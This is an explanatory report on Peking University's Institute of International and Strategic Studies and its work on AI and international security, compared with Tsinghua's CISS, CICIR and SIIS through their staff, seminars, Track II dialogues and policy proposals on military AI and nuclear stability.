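# Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies among China's think tanks on AI and international security

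## What is PKU IISS, and what does it do on AI and security?

The Institute of International and Strategic Studies at Peking University (PKU IISS) is a small foreign-policy institute in Beijing. Its scholars work mostly on the United States, relations among the great powers and China's neighbours. They study artificial intelligence (AI) as part of this work, both as a field of US-China technology competition and as something that could upset the nuclear balance. The institute is not connected to the better-known International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which has the same initials. In its English publications it signs as "IISS, PKU".

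The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese event on AI *anquan* may be about either. PKU IISS deals with security, specifically the effects of AI on war, deterrence and national security.

### How Chinese think tanks reach officials

China has party or government think tanks, university think tanks and private ones. Government think tanks work for the state bodies that own them. Examples are the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state research body in Beijing, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), under the Shanghai city government. University institutes, such as PKU IISS and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, are part of a faculty, and their researchers teach, apply for grants and publish under their own names. Private think tanks, such as the Center for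 China and Globalization in Beijing, raise their own money and have the fewest formal channels to officials. These categories overlap, since Peking University is a public institution with a party committee and PKU IISS takes commissions from ministries.

Much of what these think tanks write for officials is never published. They send these papers, known as internal reports, to party or government offices, where a leader may write a comment on one by hand. Chinese institutes count that written instruction (*pishi*) as proof of influence, and scholars list it on their CVs. *年报* (2023), the Chinese-language annual report of IISS, PKU, states in its biography of senior research fellow Zhao Minghao that top central leaders have written instructions on his advisory papers several times. Outsiders cannot check this claim because neither the papers nor the comments are public.

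In Track II dialogue, unofficial experts from different countries can try out ideas without binding their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include officials. The Beijing Xiangshan Forum is a yearly defence conference. Zhao Xiaozhuo, formerly academic director at its secretariat, told reporters that the forum moved from Track II to Track 1.5 in 2014, when official delegations grew larger and defence ministers and chiefs of staff attended (郭, 陆 and 隋, 2026, *不断发展适应时代变化，日益包容吸引全球南方，北京香山论坛20年凝聚稳定共识*).

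### A secretariat with a network of professors

Peking University opened a Center for International and Strategic Studies in May 2007 and turned it into the present institute in October 2013. The institute belongs to the university's School of International Studies but has its own president, according to its annual report for 2025. The founding president, Wang Jisi, is a scholar of American foreign policy who was dean of the School until 2013 and sat on the foreign ministry's advisory committee from 2008 to 2016. Yu Tiejun, a specialist in East Asian security, is the current president.

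Eleven people were on the institute's 2025 staff list, and one left in September. The remaining ten include an accountant, an editor, a media officer and three research assistants. Most of the research comes from professors, namely the institute's leaders and ten senior research fellows. The fellows all have teaching jobs, three of them at other universities. Their Chinese title, *teyue yanjiuyuan*, means something like "invited fellow". So PKU IISS can easily convene a seminar, but it has no standing team that could spend two years on military AI.

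Yu thanks three foundations in the 2025 report: the Tung Foundation of Hong Kong, the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) and the Pacific International Exchange Foundation. At least two of them are closely linked. IISS, PKU's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) records a visit by James Chau, then president of CUSEF and chairman of the Pacific foundation. CUSEF, founded by Hong Kong's first chief executive, Tung Chee-hwa, funds research projects at the institute. CUSEF (2025) also describes itself as a supporting organisation of that year's North Pavilion Dialogue, the institute's annual meeting of former officials and scholars from China and abroad. Other money comes from the National Social Science Fund of China and government commissions, and Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has backed a project on how Chinese and Japanese scholars understand the past. The annual reports for 2023 to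 2025 have no financial section, so the institute's budget and each donor's share of it remain unknown.

The institute's most visible product is *China International Strategy Review*, an English-language journal launched with Springer Nature in 2019. The journal received its first impact factor, 1.2, in June 2025, which ranked it 87th of 169 journals in international relations. It will go from two issues a year to four in 2027, according to IISS, PKU. The institute also publishes a Chinese edition, a book series and short briefs. In 2025 the briefs consisted of 19 issues of its *International Strategic Studies Report* and 26 issues across two digests of think-tank news and opinion. One of the more modest briefs, from December 2023, is *北京大学第九届“北阁对话”嘉宾观点综述* by three research assistants, 陈, 马 and 王 (2023). It summarises what guests said at the North Pavilion Dialogue, attributing remarks to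 unnamed speakers such as "a foreign participant".

### The salons, and how many concern AI

The Dialogue's themes from 2023 to 2025 were global security governance, the 2024 US elections and the future of American hegemony, rather than AI. AI comes up mostly at the North Pavilion Salon, a seminar series the institute started in 2021 for young and mid-career Chinese scholars. The annual reports have a short paragraph on each session, and eight of the sessions in those three years had a clear technology component.

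| Salon | Date | Theme | What the participants discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | April 2023 | US strategy towards China, seen through economic and technological security | Semiconductors, solar power, general AI |
| 14 | September 2023 | Great-power rivalry and governance amid new technology | US-China technology competition, lessons from the US-Soviet contest |
| 19 | June 2024 | Technological innovation and great-power competition | US technology and industrial policy, a US-led "technology alliance" |
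| 21 | September 2024 | US export controls | Controls on China and Chinese countermeasures |
| 23 | March 2025 | The second Trump administration | US-China competition in AI, among several other topics |
| 26 | July 2025 | Strategic stability in the digital age | Military AI, deterrence, cyberattacks |
| 27 | September 2025 | US-China technology competition | AI as one of five fields |
| 29 | December 2025 | Export controls | Rare earths, limits on scientific exchange, technology competition |

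About 40 per cent of the 20 salons the institute held from 2023 to 2025 concerned technology. The figure rises to half if we include a session on industrial policy and one on tariffs, where US technology policy was on the agenda. Only four salon descriptions, or 20 per cent, mention AI, and no salon had AI in its title. These counts come from short summaries, and people may well have discussed AI at other sessions. AI was a listed topic once in 2023, not at all in 2024 and three times in 2025, so the overall direction is still upward.

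Only one of the twenty came close to focusing on AI's effect on war: the salon of 4 July 2025 on strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate. Participants from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Peking University, Renmin University, China Foreign Affairs University and elsewhere discussed nuclear strategy, the public attribution of cyberattacks, the role of intelligence, and how to govern the risks of a military AI system over its whole life cycle. Qin (2025) reports in *Seminar on “Great Power Strategic Stability in the Digital Age”* that they expected the spread of AI to alter the conditions for strategic stability, but thought the traditional theory still had explanatory power. The summary is weak evidence of the institute's views on military AI because Qin, a research assistant there, does not record who held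 which view or how AI would alter those conditions.

Outside the salons, the institute's recorded work on AI and security is scattered. On 8 May 2023 two senior research fellows, Lei Shaohua and Qi Haotian, joined an online session on AI governance held by the Council of Councils, a think-tank network run by the US Council on Foreign Relations. That year Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, lectured at the institute on a "technoprudential" approach to governing AI. In December 2024 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding lectured to more than 400 people, in person and online, on how the spread of technology through an economy shapes the rise of great powers. The institute also funded a student project on strategic stability in the digital age in 2023, two years before its salon on the subject. In 2022 it published, and soon withdrew, a report comparing Chinese and American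 technology.

The institute's AI activity did not increase in 2026. None of the conference events it listed from January to early September had AI in the title. The closest was a January seminar with Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, on what China can gain from its high-tech achievements abroad. The 31st salon, in April, was about the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran (Ma, 2026, *The Impact of the Current U.S.-Israel-Iran Conflict on the Middle East*). Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar, listed AI as a shared danger, alongside climate change and quantum computing, in the abstract for his May lecture (IISS, PKU, 2026, *Three-Dimensional Geopolitics*). An arms control adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command authority visited in July, according to IISS, PKU.

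A twelfth North Pavilion Dialogue probably took place in autumn 2026. IISS, PKU announced a public forum for 16 October on great-power relations and the Global South, and the Dialogue had closed with a similar forum in each of the three previous years. The institute also advertised a lecture a week before the forum by Rizal Sukma, a former Indonesian ambassador who was a guest at the Dialogue in 2024 and 2025. However, the forum announcement doesn't mention a Dialogue, and the forum's theme has no apparent connection to AI.

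### Qi Haotian on military AI

The institute's journal has carried several articles on technology and power. Li Chen wrote on US-China military technology competition and Sun Xuefeng on American digital leadership, both in IISS, PKU's *CISR Vol.7. No.2* (2025). Zhao Minghao and Li Jianwen studied the American "tech right" in IISS, PKU's *CISR Vol.8. No.1* (2026). The detailed argument about AI and war, however, comes from Qi Haotian, an associate professor who teaches international security, military science and game theory. Qi wrote the Chinese perspective on AI for the US Institute of Peace (USIP) report *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2021), which paired Chinese and American authors. He then developed his argument in the institute's journal.

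Qi (2021), in *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability*, argues that AI can damage stability by working well and also by working badly.

The first half starts from game theory. Rivals who expect to face each other repeatedly have a reason for restraint, because each can punish the other later. Nuclear deterrence depends on this, since a first strike that cannot destroy the other side's weapons leaves it able to retaliate. AI that makes sensors and missiles more precise could persuade a government that a single strike would decide the conflict. That government would then give less weight to future encounters and have less reason to hold back. Qi's main example is American surveillance and automatic target recognition, which might let the United States find and track China's smaller nuclear force. China's belief in this capability would be enough to upset the balance, even if the capability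 were not real. Conventional weapons with AI guidance could also threaten missile silos, and a state that sees its nuclear weapons in danger may use them before it loses them. Faster decisions also leave less time for diplomacy.

The second half describes how such systems can fail. A system that has learned from past data may not cope when an opponent does something new, and could mistake a bluff for an attack. Opponents or third parties can feed it false inputs. Its operators often cannot tell why it made a recommendation. Qi was writing a year before ChatGPT, about systems built for single tasks, and he said they could not reason or use common sense. General-purpose models have since made that description outdated, but his points about opacity and deception do not depend on it.

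Qi thinks the usual remedy, keeping a human "in the loop" to approve each use of force, only partly works because the machine selects and arranges what the commander sees. He asks for regular talks on fail-safe mechanisms and on how existing law applies. In the longer term, he wants agreements not to attack nuclear command and surveillance systems or use autonomous weapons on missile submarines and other strategic forces, though he admits the prospects are poor.

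Qi (2026) returned to the subject in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, published in June 2026 on CUSEF's website China-US Focus. He now sorts the dangers by level. In tactical use, the risks are fairly contained. At the level of a whole theatre of operations, machine speed could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation. At the strategic level, AI affects nuclear deterrence, where the problem is wider than who controls the launch button because AI sits at many points in large systems of people and machines.

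Qi's view of competition has changed more than his list of dangers. In 2021 he wrote that framing military AI as a national contest produced only distrust. By 2026 he calls competition "both necessary and inevitable" and looks for limited cooperation within it. He builds on Xi Jinping and Joe Biden's November 2024 statement (Qi dates it to December) that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. His most specific proposal is a hotline deliberately limited to establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. Before assigning blame, the two sides would exchange the anomaly's time window, the sector affected, their confidence about who was responsible, signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain it.

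This is a better idea than the sweeping agreements of 2021 because it requires the two governments to share little more than a few facts during a crisis. But Qi does not explain why either government would believe what the other sent. He reasons throughout from theory and known software weaknesses, and neither article includes a case in which AI pushed a real crisis towards escalation.

### Whose work is it?

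The bylines of both articles list Qi's post at Peking University's international relations school. Neither mentions PKU IISS, although the institute owns the journal that published the first article and lists Qi as a senior research fellow. The arguments are therefore those of a scholar with a title at the institute, and neither article presents them as the institute's position. The same applies to the journal's other contributors, many of whom work elsewhere.

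PKU IISS is even easier to confuse with another institute on AI governance. Peking University's project on "Building a Global Consensus on Artificial Intelligence Guardrails" belongs to the Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU), not PKU IISS. iGCU's executive director is Wang Dong, a professor at the School of International Studies and a regular guest at the North Pavilion Dialogue. Qiming Venture Partners, a venture-capital firm, supports the project. On 6 June 2026 Wang presented the project's first report, on the international landscape of AI governance, to reviewers from law, computer science and communication studies, according to iGCU's *Building Artificial Intelligence Guardrails* (2026). None of the four team members at that meeting is on the PKU IISS staff or fellows list for 2025.

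Other parts of the university also work on AI. One of Wang's reviewers, the law professor Zhang Ping, directs an AI Safety and Governance Center at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The School of International Studies runs its own events. Its report *The International Relations Sub-Forum of Beijing Forum 2025 Successfully Held* describes a November 2025 session that opened with remarks on AI. The name "Peking University" on an AI paper is therefore weak evidence that PKU IISS was involved.

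## How does its AI work differ from that of Tsinghua's CISS, CICIR and SIIS?

The main difference is organisational. CISS has a permanent AI project with its own group of experts and holds regular talks on AI with Americans and Europeans. CICIR has an institute for technology and cyber security, and SIIS runs a cyberspace centre together with the Communist Party's commission on internet policy. PKU IISS works on AI through seminars and articles by individual professors.

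### CISS

Tsinghua University opened CISS on 7 November 2018 with Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as founding chair. CISS reports to the university as a whole, while PKU IISS belongs to a single school. *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Lu, Tian and colleagues that SIIS published, lists a research project on AI and international security as one of CISS's six divisions. CISS does commissioned research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance.

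CISS's most visible AI specialist is Xiao Qian, its deputy director. Two fellows, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting, also write on the subject. Six of the ten items that CISS posted on its English research page between February 2025 and September 2026 concern AI. They include a report on how non-state groups might misuse AI and an account of a December 2025 symposium with the International Committee of the Red Cross on technology in humanitarian work. Xiao and Dong each wrote an essay on AI for CISS's review of the year, *Inflection Point 2025*, by An, Wang and colleagues. Xiao also hosts a podcast. Its July 2026 episode, CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), featured a guest from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and covered the same subject as PKU IISS's salon a year earlier.

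### The dialogue with Brookings

CISS and the Washington think tank Brookings have held a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. Fu Ying started it with John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of NATO-led forces in Afghanistan. The two led the first three rounds, the South China Morning Post reported. Two philanthropic organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, co-sponsor the dialogue, according to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. The participants are policy scholars, technical experts and former officials. They include Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, who opened a public event on the talks in January 2025 (Brookings 2025).

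*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that the teams met about twice a year, even when relations between the two governments were at their worst, and held their in-person meetings in third countries. They also invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. CISS counted nine rounds of talks by February 2024, twelve by February 2025 and fourteen by June 2026, so the pace has held at roughly two a year.

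The experts first discussed which targets AI weapons should never attack, what data such weapons should learn from, how to secure them and how the laws of war apply. They then turned to confidence-building measures, which help rivals understand each other's behaviour, for example through advance notice of military exercises. Public cases of military AI were scarce, so the teams invented scenarios to debate. Some involved lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, others AI in space or the deep ocean, and later ones a large language model that helps commanders make battlefield decisions.

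Vocabulary was a separate problem. Xiao and Zhu report that a working group reached consensus on 25 terms but still disagreed about where autonomy ends and intelligence begins. The two sides probably did not agree on identical definitions, because Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* describes two parallel glossaries, one by each team, meant to show what each side means by a word. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each side defined nine of them. A CISS text posted in January 2026 notes that Chinese writing has no established definition of "loss of control" over AI, and treats the phrase simply as the opposite of control.

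The best public sample of the discussion is *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint article by two members of each delegation. The main part, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases. The crisis starts with a technical failure or with a government's decision to use a system in a dangerous way. The other side sees only the resulting action, such as a drone crossing a line. The action has an effect, which may include civilian deaths, and the injured state responds. If it responds with AI-enabled weapons, the cycle can begin again.

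Governments cannot regulate every possible trigger, so Sisson offers three ways to rank them. They could multiply each trigger's probability by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could count the scenarios in which each might occur, but no list of scenarios is complete. Or they could start with the systems closest to deployment, but forecasts of when a weapon will be ready go out of date. Sun would put systems near deployment first and monitor the rest. Sun also warns that a human "in the loop" often gives only formal approval, a concern similar to Qi Haotian's.

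Kahl and Xiao disagree about what stands in the way. Kahl points to the difficulty of verification, since an outside observer can hardly tell a drone that runs AI software from one that does not, and inspection by the other side could expose weaknesses. Xiao (2025), in a contribution that CISS republished on 18 November, blames a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe, and concludes that the two countries must first rebuild basic trust. The verification problem is harder to remove, because it would remain even if relations improved. It also weakens some of Kahl's own proposals, such as a promise by both militaries to have a human authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, because neither could confirm that the other had kept it.

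### The June 2026 paper on AI in China and the United States

In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In June CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of five short essays by members of its AI project team. Qi wrote the essay on military competition and cooperation, and is listed there under his Peking University title.

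Xiao argues that safety is one of the few areas where the two countries can still work together, and singles out AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government under attack might not be able to tell a malfunction from a hostile act, so Xiao wants better channels for reporting major AI incidents and wants the two countries to discuss safety testing together.

Sun is more cautious about the military side and for now sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and thinks the two governments should also consider how AI might benefit nuclear systems. Instead of a full ban, they could break nuclear systems down into steps of deployment and decision, and look for the steps where AI is dangerous enough to justify a red line. Sun would also invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt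 the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which China and the United States endorsed in 2024.

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, compares American and Chinese approaches to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and reason across many fields. Lu describes the American approach as "model-centric", with a few large companies concentrating computing power on ever stronger models. This can bring quick breakthroughs but makes it hard to change course if the method stalls. China spreads computing networks, data and applications through the economy, which Lu considers steadier, though costly to coordinate and unlikely to produce breakthroughs on a predictable date. Lu does not rank one approach above the other. The comparison is weaker on the Chinese side because Lu concedes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept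 of AGI, so the claim that their policies amount to a path towards it is Lu's interpretation.

Dong writes about disinformation. Anyone can make a convincing fake video in minutes, but forensic experts need days or weeks to check it, and a government may have reacted by then. Dong's model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after a message from Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis took close to twelve hours to receive and decode. Dong proposes that the US and Chinese governments agree to consult for a few hours before responding politically to AI-generated content in a crisis. They would also make their labels for the origin of images readable by each other's systems, and publish more official records for language models to draw on. Dong says the US-China talks have barely touched the subject. The American team had raised it publicly in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork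 for US-China AI dialogue*, which called for early guidelines on AI-generated media in political processes.

The essays contain policy arguments and no new data. China-US Focus published Xiao's and Sun's on 11 May, days before the two presidents met, so neither essay covers what the presidents agreed. The paper is useful mainly as a list of topics the Chinese participants would like to see discussed in the official dialogue.

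### The talks with Europeans

CISS held four more dialogues in 2024 and 2025, this time between Chinese and European experts. Its partner was the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. People from think tanks, international organisations, universities and technology companies took part. According to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they first sorted AI's security risks into categories, then tested them on two scenarios, and finally discussed confidence-building measures.

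In the maritime scenario, an AI system that advised commanders misidentified a civilian ship. Participants traced the danger to poor training data and to the lack of a standard way for agencies and countries to contact each other after such an incident. The second scenario involved AI-enabled weapons in a land conflict and raised the question of whether the system's designers, its operators or the people supervising the decision are accountable for unintended harm.

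The participants wanted to build confidence in stages, starting with technical faults such as bias and unreliability and then sharing information about incidents. They also recommended slowing some AI-assisted decisions to give people time to judge. They were also concerned that private companies control much of the technology while governments negotiate the rules. They suggested inviting defence and foreign ministry officials to observe future rounds, as the Brookings dialogue already does.

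These conclusions are much less specific than Kahl's list or Qi's hotline. The summary includes the fact that Chinese and European priorities differed on some issues, but it doesn't identify those issues or attribute any view to either side. It shows which dangers both groups recognise, but not where a negotiation would run into trouble.

### CICIR

Foreign analysts link CICIR to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Li Yan directs CICIR's Institute of Science, Technology and Cyber Security. Li's English bylines mention this post but not the ministry.

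In November 2024, CICIR was one of fifteen Chinese institutions behind the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*. Li's recent writing covers both competition with the United States and global rules.

Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, assesses the executive order that Trump signed on 24 November 2025 to combine federal scientific data, laboratory supercomputers and automated experiments. The US government compared the plan with the Manhattan Project. Li rejects the comparison because the wartime project worked in secret towards one engineering goal, whereas AI advances in many places at once through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power. Li takes Chinese developers' progress despite American chip controls as evidence that computing power alone does not decide the outcome. Li thinks anyone who tries to steer AI research through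 one national platform probably underestimates how decentralised innovation is. Li also expects trouble from cuts to federal research funding, an ageing power grid and the difficulty of getting agencies, universities and companies to share data.

Most of those practical objections are fair, but Li's reading of the order is less reliable. Li writes that the order names no country, yet a few lines later says it acknowledges that American science lags behind China's.

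In June 2026, Li wrote about global AI rules in the first issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance*, a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). Technology now changes within months while negotiations take years, and Li thinks conflicting aims will keep that gap open. Governments want safety without losing innovation, and they need joint rules while competing for advantage. National security can also clash with the wider public interest. Li's example is the Pentagon's 2026 decision to put the American company Anthropic on a restricted list after the company refused to allow the use of its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Even shared ethical principles mean different things in different cultures.

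Li therefore recommends modest steps first, such as common risk categories and cooperation on detecting deepfakes. For the gravest dangers, however, Li wants binding limits with two thresholds. A "yellow line" would bring closer monitoring and restrictions on use for models with unexpected abilities or signs of crossing boundaries. A "red line" would apply to any system that could credibly cause mass casualties, collapse society or threaten human survival. Its developers would have to stop research and deployment immediately while a third party checked the system. Li would also prohibit AI from copying or improving itself without human approval.

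This goes well beyond the risks of war that Qi and most CISS authors focus on, and it resembles proposals from AI safety researchers in the West. Its weak point is enforcement. Li does not say who would declare that a model had crossed a red line, or why competing powers would obey, despite explaining in the same article why international summits have mostly produced voluntary guidelines.

### SIIS

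SIIS dates from 1960 and works under the Shanghai city government. According to SIIS's *Introduction*, it is also a policy advisory institution accredited by the foreign ministry, and it set up its cyberspace centre jointly with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body for internet policy. The centre opened in 2018, and its work includes AI security, the digital economy and support for Chinese technology companies going abroad. SIIS's *Center for International Cyberspace Governance* lists only one expert, Feng Shuai.

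Feng has taken over the post of secretary-general, which Lu Chuanying held in 2023 before moving to Tongji. According to his SIIS staff profile, *Feng Shuai*, he is also deputy director of the SIIS institute for strategic and security studies, and he divides his time between AI, Russia and Eurasia, and the security of China's neighbourhood.

The centre's largest AI publication is still the 2023 report that Lu and Feng wrote with five others. They argue that the United States, Britain and other rich countries are trying to dominate international AI rule-making, and that developing countries have too little say. They want China to speak for those countries and press for rules through the United Nations, but also to set up talks with the United States and Britain on AI safety and stability.

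SIIS's recent output is smaller. Feng (2026) said in *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration*, remarks posted in May 2026, that militaries had built large language models into command systems and tried out drone swarms and robot dogs in combat. Feng sees no real convergence between Chinese, American and European regulation. He also wrote an article with Zhang Tianyu on international organisations for the Fudan journal's first issue. In April 2026 SIIS, Fudan and the University of International Relations released a report at a forum on AI governance (CGAIG, 2026), but the report was about the Global South's role in global governance generally.

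SIIS's foreign contacts include the Council of Councils and T20, the think-tank network attached to the G20. Both cover many subjects besides AI.

### PKU IISS beside the other three

There is no public evidence that PKU IISS has a standing AI programme or an AI dialogue comparable to CISS's. Its closest equivalent in form to the CISS dialogue is the North Pavilion Dialogue, whose recent themes did not include AI. PKU IISS may do unpublished AI work for ministries, but a series of international meetings like CISS's would be harder to keep out of the institute's annual reports.

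| Institute | Supervising body | AI programme | Main AI output, 2025–26 | Foreign partners or outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS | Tsinghua University | AI and international security project, since 2019 | Glossaries, dialogue summary, June 2026 essays | Brookings, Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, UNIDIR, Red Cross |
| CICIR | State body; foreign analysts link it to the Ministry of State Security | Part of its technology and cyber security institute | Li Yan's articles | China-US Focus |
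| SIIS | Shanghai city government | Part of its cyberspace centre, since 2018 | Feng Shuai's article and remarks | Council of Councils, T20 |
| PKU IISS | Peking University | No public evidence of one | Salons; articles by individual fellows | Visiting lecturers; no public evidence of a regular AI dialogue |

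## Which people and events connect the institutes?

Scholars from the four institutes often attend the same meetings, and a few hold posts at two institutes at once. On AI, PKU IISS is connected to the other three mainly through Qi Haotian, who works with CISS. There is no public evidence that PKU IISS has written an AI report or hosted an AI event with CISS, CICIR or SIIS.

### Two scholars with posts at PKU IISS and CISS

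Li Chen is an associate professor and associate dean at Renmin University's School of International Studies. CISS lists him as a non-resident fellow of its China Forum and as a fellow at PKU IISS. His connection with CISS goes back to at least 2023, when PKU IISS described him as an invited expert at CISS. He works on military strategy, great-power relations and the history of war. He has joined unofficial talks with Americans on crisis management and with the British on strategic stability.

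His known work closest to AI is an article in PKU IISS's journal on US-China military technology competition. His CISS profile does not list AI among his research interests.

Li directs a "Center for International Security and Strategy", which has the same English name as CISS but is a different body. PKU IISS places it at Renmin University, while CISS places it at the Chenghai Institute for Global Development and Security.

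Zhao Minghao is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai and, according to PKU IISS, an adjunct senior fellow at CISS. In 2023 he led an internal PKU IISS project on America's new system of alliances and its competition with China, represented the institute at a Council of Councils meeting, and translated John Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* for its book series.

Zhao writes about technology as a matter of American politics and policy. In June 2026, PKU IISS's journal published his article with Li Jianwen on the American "tech right". Three weeks later, his article with Chen Yutong on how great-power competition is reshaping US policy on scientific and technical talent appeared in a journal issue posted by SIIS (2026). Neither article's title is about AI in war.

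The two dual appointments are weak evidence of cooperation on AI. Both men have their main jobs at other universities, and CISS did not name either as a speaker at its AI meetings in October 2025, January 2026 or July 2026.

### Moves between institutes

Zhai Kun worked at CICIR before he became a professor at Peking University and a senior research fellow of PKU IISS. He ran CICIR's institute for South Asia, Southeast Asia and Oceania from 2007 to 2011, and then its institute for world politics until 2014. He presumably still knows people at CICIR, but he left more than a decade ago and his field is Southeast Asia and the Asia-Pacific, so his career is poor evidence of any current link on AI.

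Lu Chuanying's career connects SIIS and CISS but not PKU IISS. Lu was a nonresident fellow of CISS while working at SIIS. After moving to Tongji University, Lu contributed an essay to CISS's June 2026 paper on AI and gave introductory remarks at its seminar on military AI a few weeks later.

CISS did not name SIIS among the institutions at its AI meetings in 2026, but Tongji was at two of them. The most likely explanation is that the connection was Lu's own and moved with Lu. CISS's lists are incomplete, so someone from SIIS may have attended without being mentioned.

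### The North Pavilion Dialogue and other high-level meetings

The North Pavilion Dialogue brings in more senior people. SIIS's president, Chen Dongxiao, attended in 2023 and 2025, and Cui Liru, a special adviser to CICIR, attended in 2023. IISS, PKU named nobody from CISS, CICIR or SIIS among the prominent Chinese guests in 2024.

Over the three years, PKU IISS named 29 Chinese guests from outside the institute, counting repeat guests each time they attended. Three of the 29 came from SIIS or CICIR, and none attended under a CISS title. Li Chen attended in 2023, but as a fellow of PKU IISS. The Tsinghua scholar Yan Xuetong attended every year, but he belongs to the university's Institute of International Relations, which is separate from CISS.

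AI was not the theme in any of those years. The 2024 meeting touched on the challenges of technological change, along with wars in Europe and the Middle East and the American elections. The summary in IISS, PKU's *The 11th Annual “North Pavilion Dialogue” Conference* (2025) covers American politics, transatlantic disputes and the Middle East, but not technology. Chen and Cui may have discussed AI informally, but their attendance is evidence only that they know each other.

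Fu Ying, CISS's founding chair, and Yu Tiejun, PKU IISS's president, both took part in a forum at the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse in Beijing on 28 June 2024. It marked the 70th anniversary of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, a set of Chinese foreign-policy principles. Fu chaired the sub-forum on global governance and Yu gave a speech. PKU IISS co-organised the sub-forums with four other bodies, not including CISS, and introduced Fu by her former diplomatic posts rather than her position at Tsinghua. Both have diplomatic connections, so their attendance at this anniversary event is little evidence of a partnership between their institutes.

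Tsinghua co-hosts its own high-level gathering, the World Peace Forum, with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs. Chen Dongxiao, SIIS's president, spoke there in July 2026 alongside Thomas Fingar, an American specialist on China, and Kim Sung-hwan, a former South Korean foreign minister. *Steering new dynamics in Asia-Pacific* (Fingar, Kim and Chen, 2026) discusses regional cooperation. Kim had been a guest at all three North Pavilion Dialogues, and PKU IISS advertised a lecture by Fingar in April 2026. The two universities invite some of the same guests, but Chen can deal with Tsinghua directly, without going through PKU IISS.

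### Who attended the meetings on AI

Who attends meetings on AI or technology competition is a better test of the links between the institutes. The table covers PKU IISS's four technology-related salons of 2025 and four CISS meetings on AI.

| Date | Host | Subject | Participants the host named from the other institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | PKU IISS | Second Trump administration, including AI competition | None; "Tsinghua University" with no unit given |
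| July 2025 | PKU IISS | Strategic stability and military AI | None |
| September 2025 | PKU IISS | US-China technology competition | CICIR, SIIS |
| October 2025 | CISS | AI, security and governance | Qi Haotian, under a different Peking University title |
| December 2025 | PKU IISS | Export controls | None |
| January 2026 | CISS | AI and international security | CICIR; "Peking University" with no unit given |
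| May 2026 | CISS | Risks of frontier AI | None |
| July 2026 | CISS | Military AI | CICIR |

The October 2025 symposium was the most international of the CISS meetings. More than thirty experts came from nine countries, according to CISS (2025), and over a hundred people took part in the public question session. Qi sat on the public panel with researchers from UNIDIR, the Open Data Institute, Fudan and Tsinghua. They discussed how military uses of AI relate to international law, what the United Nations should do, and which confidence-building measures might work.

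In October, CISS introduced Qi, who holds several titles at Peking University, as deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Peace Studies and did not mention PKU IISS. The center and PKU IISS are close, and they ran a seminar on Northeast Asian security together in Qingdao that December. Still, the introduction doesn't establish that Qi was representing PKU IISS.

At the January 2026 forum, nearly thirty experts discussed military AI, its misuse by non-state groups and the prospects for arms control. CISS (2026) listed only Chinese institutions as participants, including Peking University, but named no one from the university. The participant could have been Qi or someone from one of the university's other AI programmes. The list also includes the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, which is easily confused with SIIS but is a separate institution.

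At a seminar held by CISS on 1 July 2026, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, briefed the Chinese participants on United Nations consultations about military AI held two weeks earlier (CISS, 2026). They went on to discuss how to judge whether humans have meaningful control of an AI-enabled operation, and whether states' legal reviews of new weapons should cover autonomous ones. Neither Peking University nor SIIS is on the seminar's list of institutions, but the list ends with "other universities", so it is only weak evidence that nobody from Peking University came.

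CICIR took part in both the January and July meetings. One of the July speakers was a Li Yan, whose affiliation CISS did not give. This was probably the Li Yan whom China-US Focus lists as director of CICIR's technology and cyber security institute, since CICIR took part and the session was about AI and warfare. If so, CICIR sent its senior AI specialist, and CISS's working contact with CICIR on military AI is better documented than PKU IISS's.

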